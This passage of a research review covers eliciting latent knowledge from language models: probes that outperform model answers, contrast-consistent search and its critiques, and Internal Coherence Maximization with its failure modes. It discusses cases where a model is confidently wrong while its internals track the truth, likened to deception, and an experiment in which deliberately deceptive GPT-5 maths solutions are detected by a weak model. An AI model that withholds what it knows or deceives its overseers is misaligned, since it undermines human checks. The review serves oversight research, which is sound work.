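| Bank marketing | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.692 | 0.652 | 0.878 |

LoID beat AutoElicit on 12 of 15 datasets, so the model's word probabilities were usually more useful than the priors it wrote down. The cancer dataset had never been published, so the model can't have memorised it. LoID failed where general knowledge was a poor guide. One example is the effect of a bank's phone calls, which depends on the campaign. Another is the output of a particular power plant, where LoID's squared error was 510, compared with 24 for the neutral prior.

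Some of the reported gains are overstated. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi say that LoID closes 83.8% of the gap to representative data in medical and demographic tasks, but this result comes from a single dataset, about incomes, which they had also used to choose the language model. On that dataset, the AUROC falls from 0.745 to 0.562 when Gemma 3 27B replaces Gemma 2 27B. For a dataset on noise from aircraft wings, they report that LoID closed 68.9% of the gap, but the share calculated from their own error figures is 31%. LoID beat the neutral prior on seven of the 11 datasets not used for tuning.

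The wording may also cause trouble, because a "negative" impact on stroke could mean two opposite things, either that a variable lowers the risk or that it is bad for the patient.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

A model can estimate economic statistics from general information, so it is hard to tell whether it had stored a particular figure. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues chose facts that are hard to infer: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Knowledge again means ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

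The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and had another language model mark them. They added the correct answer to the candidates if it never came up. They compared four ways of scoring the candidates. The three external methods were the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the model's own rating of the answer.

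The internal method is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. It measured more knowledge than the best external method for every model and every type of fact. The advantage averaged 40%, but varied from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the advantage was 12.5% for the larger and newer Qwen3-32B.

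P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them. Asking Llama directly recovered most of what the probe found.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The probe was probably not just favouring answers the model was likely to give, because these answers were so improbable that they never appeared in the samples.

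This knowledge is hard to put to use. The next table shows how often different ways of choosing among the 1,000 samples gave a correct answer, averaged over the three models:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
| Most common answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
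| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improves on the default answer by only 2.5 points. It would gain another 8 points if someone added the correct answer to the list, but that requires already knowing the answer. The probe shows that the model can recognise these facts, which is a weaker ability than recalling them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context might bring out such facts without a probe. Rewording the question made no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons. Showing the model the source text that leads up to the fact often works, but it requires having that text.

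### Looking further down the list of next words

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for unused facts with a simpler method. A model asked for the capital of Washington state might answer "Seattle" while giving a high probability to the start of "Olympia". Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ most probable next tokens. For Llama 3 8B on general-knowledge questions from DBpedia, Hits@k rises from 17.2% at $k = 1$ to 57.9% at $k = 5$.

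These figures almost certainly overstate what the model knows. A token counts as a hit if it shares any three consecutive letters with the answer, so "king" would match "Washington". With 100 tokens to choose from, the score reaches about 90%, but many of these matches could be accidental. Ordinary scoring of the same model's answers gave only 5% to 10%, depending on how well known the subject was. Even a genuine hit doesn't show that the model can tell the right answer from the other four candidates, which is what Gekhman and colleagues require.

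A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The prompt allowed the models to answer "unsure", and Tao and colleagues blocked that reply so the models had to give their next choice. On the best-known DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. So the larger model had been replying "unsure" to about half the questions it could answer correctly. Blocking "unsure" also forces guesses on questions a model can't answer, so these gains come with more wrong answers.

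### What a probe can learn from its labels

To keep the probe from learning the facts from its labels, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, book or company appeared in both the training and the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, and on the model's representations of those words before any processing. These classifiers fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right only 49% to 51% of the time on new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the processed hidden states was right 64% of the time. Since the labels contained no facts that helped with the test, the probe's extra accuracy must have come from the model.

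The labels still show the probe what a correct answer looks like in the hidden states, so a fair comparison also trains the model. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, did this with GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. After fine-tuning on correct answers, the model's own answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and by 4.0 on factual claims, and lost by 1.7 on general yes-or-no questions. So given the same kind of training, the output can be at least as good as a probe. (Some methods look for a direction that separates true from false statements without using labels at all.)

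### When probes and answers disagree

When a probe gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, that doesn't by itself show that the model is hiding something. Liu and colleagues sorted cases by whether the model and the probe each gave the correct answer a low, middling or high probability. Only cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right resemble deception, and even for those, the researchers make no claim about intent.

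Such cases were common only in CREAK, the set of factual claims, where the probe also often made confident errors. Most other disagreements arose because the model or the probe was unsure. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was undecided, so the probe did better largely because its confidence was more realistic.

The probe and the model were also good at different questions. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average of their probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 separate examples. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

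| | General questions (BoolQ) | Science (SciQ) | Claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On science questions, adding the model's answers to the probe's predictions improved results by almost 2 points, even though the model's answers were worse than the probe's. The probe was therefore not simply reading out information missing from the answers, since each had some information that the other lacked.

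*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option and another to predict which option the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model, and the second's accuracy was often above 90%. The hidden states therefore carry information about both the right answer and the answer the model is about to give, even when these differ.

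### How much is already in the output scores

GPT-J scored 50.4% on factual claims, about what guessing would give, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may be the cause. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how a model can score 50% while its output contains most of the right information.

One study gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on the model's hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even though it was tested on types of argument absent from its training data.

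This looks like a clear case of hidden knowledge. But a model answers "yes" whenever "yes" is more probable than "no", so its answer depends on the margin

$$m = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

being above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, the margin was always above zero, but it was higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. On its own, with no probe, it had an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.93, so that "yes" counts only if it is about 19 times as likely as "no", raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

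| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin falls from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no".

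Choosing the new cut-off so that half of the answers are "yes" also gave 81.0%, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, not the label of each one. Four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new cut-off. They moved the average margin close to zero but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. Written reasoning did better, at 90.2%, so it must do more than correct the model's bias towards "yes".

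Villuri and colleagues conclude that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That fits their task, but a bad cut-off can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who measured only how answers to the same question rank against each other. Moving a cut-off doesn't change that ranking, and the probe still beat every external method. The question remains open for the economic statistics, because Buckmann and colleagues compared their regression with the number the model wrote. A fairer test would compare it with the average of all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities.

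Probes can also pick up information that has little to do with the intended task. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions and probes predicted which were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the 4-billion-parameter model's hidden states did.

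*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies a version of the second-model control, suggested earlier for follow-up questions, to probes that predict a model's errors. It trains another probe on a different model's hidden states for the same question. This control matters less when a probe recovers a fact about the world, such as a book's author, because two models can encode the same fact.

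## Labelling data by the model's own consistency, without human labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from examples labelled with correct answers. When nobody can supply those answers, consistency could be a substitute. True statements don't contradict each other, so one could search a model for a set of answers that are consistent with each other, though a set of wrong answers can also be consistent.

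### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this idea to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. It records the model's hidden state for each statement. It then subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", to remove the effect of the last word.
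3. It trains a linear probe to turn the two states into probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that the statements are true.

The probe minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

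Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Direct prompting reached 62.8%, or 67.2% after calibration, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Calibration, which corrects the models' bias towards one answer word, gave about half the improvement that CCS did. CCS separates answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better result, which requires some labels.

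CCS seemed to help most when a prompt misled the model. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. The unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, because models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers.

### Why other features pass the same test

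Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

$$\big(h - (1 - (1 - h))\big)^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

This is the lowest possible loss, although the probe's output does not depend on whether the answers are true. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training produces. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt and ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive, and many of its probes identified the random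 word perfectly.

In a more realistic test, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

The consistency condition may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried using just the direction in which the paired hidden states differed most, and this was right 70.1% of the time, almost as often as CCS. Both methods seem to find the most prominent feature, whether or not that feature is truth.

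### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. The auxiliary task is to predict one example's label from a prompt containing the other examples and their labels. ICM uses the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't need a probe.

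For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high when each label is probable given all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

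1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and favours those with a logical connection to examples it has labelled.
3. It gives this example the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the conflicting pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
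5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape from a poor start. The temperature $T$ falls during the search, so the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by 1 is 90% at the beginning and about 42% after 2,500 steps.

### A run on four statements

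Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with these statements:

- 1: Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- 2: Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- 3: Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- 4: Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4. A search might go as follows, with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 1$:

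| Step | Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1 true | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Add statement 2 | 1 false, 2 true | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Add statement 4 | 1 false, 2 true, 4 true | 0.85 | −0.49 |
| Add statement 3 | 1 false, 2 true, 3 false, 4 true | 0.90 | −0.42 |

Suppose that when the search reaches statement 2, the model copies the only label it has seen and predicts "true". This contradicts the label of statement 1, so ICM compares the two consistent options. "1 true, 2 false" scores −1.83 if each of its labels has a probability of 0.4. "1 false, 2 true" scores higher, so ICM chooses it and corrects the random starting label.

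Labelling all four statements true would make the labels very easy to predict. At a probability of 0.95 each, they score −0.21, but two contradictions, each counted twice, lower the score to −4.21. But with the paper's usual starting value of $\alpha = 50$, this labelling would score −14.3, higher than the correct one at −21.1. The penalty can therefore be too weak to prevent contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

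Reversing all four correct labels gives a labelling that is just as logically consistent. It scores lower only if the model assigns the reversed labels a lower probability. For example, it scores −2.04 if each reversed label has a probability of 0.6. The choice between the two labellings therefore depends on what the model learned about harmlessness from its training text.

### Results against human labels

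Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models from the Llama 3 family, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. On GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. On TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and on Alpaca it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They labelled 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, then fine-tuned the same model on those labels:

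| Accuracy on new examples | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuned on true labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned on crowd workers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

ICM came within about a point of true labels and beat crowd workers' labels by 2.5 points. Noise in the training labels may explain the 2.5-point gain, because only one person labelled each Alpaca training pair, while the test used the majority view of four.

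ICM's labels also worked better than true labels with enough random errors added to match ICM's accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

The models had a larger advantage over people at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators averaged 60% accuracy, while a model fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 79.7% and one fine-tuned on true labels reached 80.5%. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check answers that the annotators found hard to judge.

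### Training an assistant

Companies often train assistants with a *reward model*, which scores replies and usually learns from human preferences. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model on them. Because the pairs were too long to fit in one prompt, they used a variant that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses it to relabel the remaining part.

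With Claude 4 Sonnet, this reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better reply. It beat one trained on 512 high-quality human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The human labels helped most on two difficult sets, one of them in mathematics, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. ICM is therefore more attractive when good human labels are scarce.

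Wen and colleagues then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with each kind of reward model. The assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

### How much of the gain needs ICM

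Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets in 2026. Adding examples with random labels to the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between direct prompting and prompting with many true labels. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model the format and the kind of question.

Their best simple method was *bootstrapping* with a consistency check. The model labels some examples by direct prompting, and those guesses become the examples in the prompt for the next batch. Between rounds, the method resolves contradictions in favour of the answer the model is most confident about. With prompting, this closed 83% to 100% of the gap, and with fine-tuning, 91% to 99%. It did so without explicitly searching for labels that predict each other, so most of ICM's gain doesn't seem to depend on its elaborate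 search.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because each step recalculates the probability of every label so far. Labelling 2,560 examples would take at least 3.3 million passes through the model. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four powerful chips to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with true labels could have stopped it at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where there are none.

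Some of the original comparisons also favour ICM. For TruthfulQA, the consistency rule groups answers to a question by whether they are actually true or false, so it leaks information about the correct labels. If a question has four false answers that contradict each other, the rule allows only "all true" or "all false", which makes the right choice easy. On the blog task, direct prompting reached about 75% in the replication, up from about 65% in the original, leaving only about 3 points between direct prompting and prompting with true labels.

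The simple methods kept up with fine-tuning on true labels when the training sets had about 2,000 examples, but not when they had about 30,000. With the larger sets, fine-tuning on true labels improved by about 10 points, while the methods without true labels mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training sets teach the model something new, which its own labels can't do. They did not test ICM at this size.

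*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the gain comes from. It treats ICM, bootstrapping and debate between copies of a model as related ways of finding answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model. On this view, the human supervision is already in the pre-training text, and the search makes use of it. The theory favours a pretrained model that closely matches the source of the correct answers, but its guarantee concerns the worst case and doesn't show that the method beats alternatives in practice.

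A more coherent set of answers can be less accurate. In their test of a related algorithm, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on 100 maths problems rose from 24.9% to an average peak of 45.9%, then fell to 35.6% by the last round of the search.

### Coherent but wrong labellings

Wen and colleagues designed one task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as better. ICM identified the better poem no more accurately than chance. The model doesn't consider poems better for mentioning the sun, so ICM had no basis for finding this preference. People who want a model to follow an unusual rule have to state it or give examples.

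ICM can fail more dangerously when the model has learned the right concept but another is easier to predict. Suppose that ICM labels 100 solutions to maths problems, and each prompt mentions whether a character agrees with the solution. If labels based on correctness have a probability of 0.85 each, they score −16.3 in total with $\alpha = 1$. Labels based on the character's opinion might have a probability of 0.98 each and score −2.0 in total. If the character never supports two conflicting solutions, both labellings are logically consistent, and ICM would favour the wrong one.

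ICM is still more selective than the CCS loss, because a labelling scores well only if the model can infer the pattern from examples. This excludes arbitrary patterns, but not popular misconceptions or the views of a political group. In a discussion of their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a 70% probability that consistency-based methods in general are not directly helpful. They expect language models to represent many people's beliefs, since this helps predict what those people write, and each set of beliefs can be consistent.

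*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a follow-up to ICM, uses ICM to predict how people from different countries would answer opinion questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, its labels were 75% accurate for Brazil and 83.5% for Britain. ICM can thus find a coherent set of views that belongs to a particular group. This is useful for predicting the group's opinions, but it is a worry if ICM is being used to find the truth.

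*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested how often such confusions happen, using CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed at random with one of two maths solutions. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

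Unbalanced data caused further errors. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands, of which at least 99% were safe, then tested how well they detected malicious ones. None of the methods that learned from these commands had an AUROC above 0.75. The methods also failed to show when a question had no correct answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, they were about as confident about the politics as about the maths.

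### Where people can't check the answers

These failures matter most when people can't check the labels, which is also when ICM would be most useful. By checking a sample, people can notice that a method has tracked political leaning instead of truth. Without that check, the wrong labels look as coherent as the right ones, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure may stay hidden until it does serious harm.

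One partial remedy is to use true labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. This approach also confused truth with political leaning, and combining it with label-free methods helped only sometimes.

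Consistency can also help a weak model check a stronger one. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult maths problems, along with deliberately wrong but convincing ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution individually. But honest solutions to related problems raised one another's probabilities more than deceptive ones did, and this difference was a better way to tell the two kinds apart. The experiment is preliminary, and the instruction to deceive may have changed the style of the solutions as well as their correctness.

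Questions about values may have no agreed answers, which is why Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Wen and colleagues suggest having people write the principles an assistant should follow and using ICM to label which replies follow them. People would still need to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

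Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest a check that needs no correct answers. Researchers can add an irrelevant feature to the examples at random, such as a fictional expert's opinion, and see whether the labels follow it. If they do, the method isn't reliable for that task, but even if they don't, the labels could still follow another feature that nobody tested.
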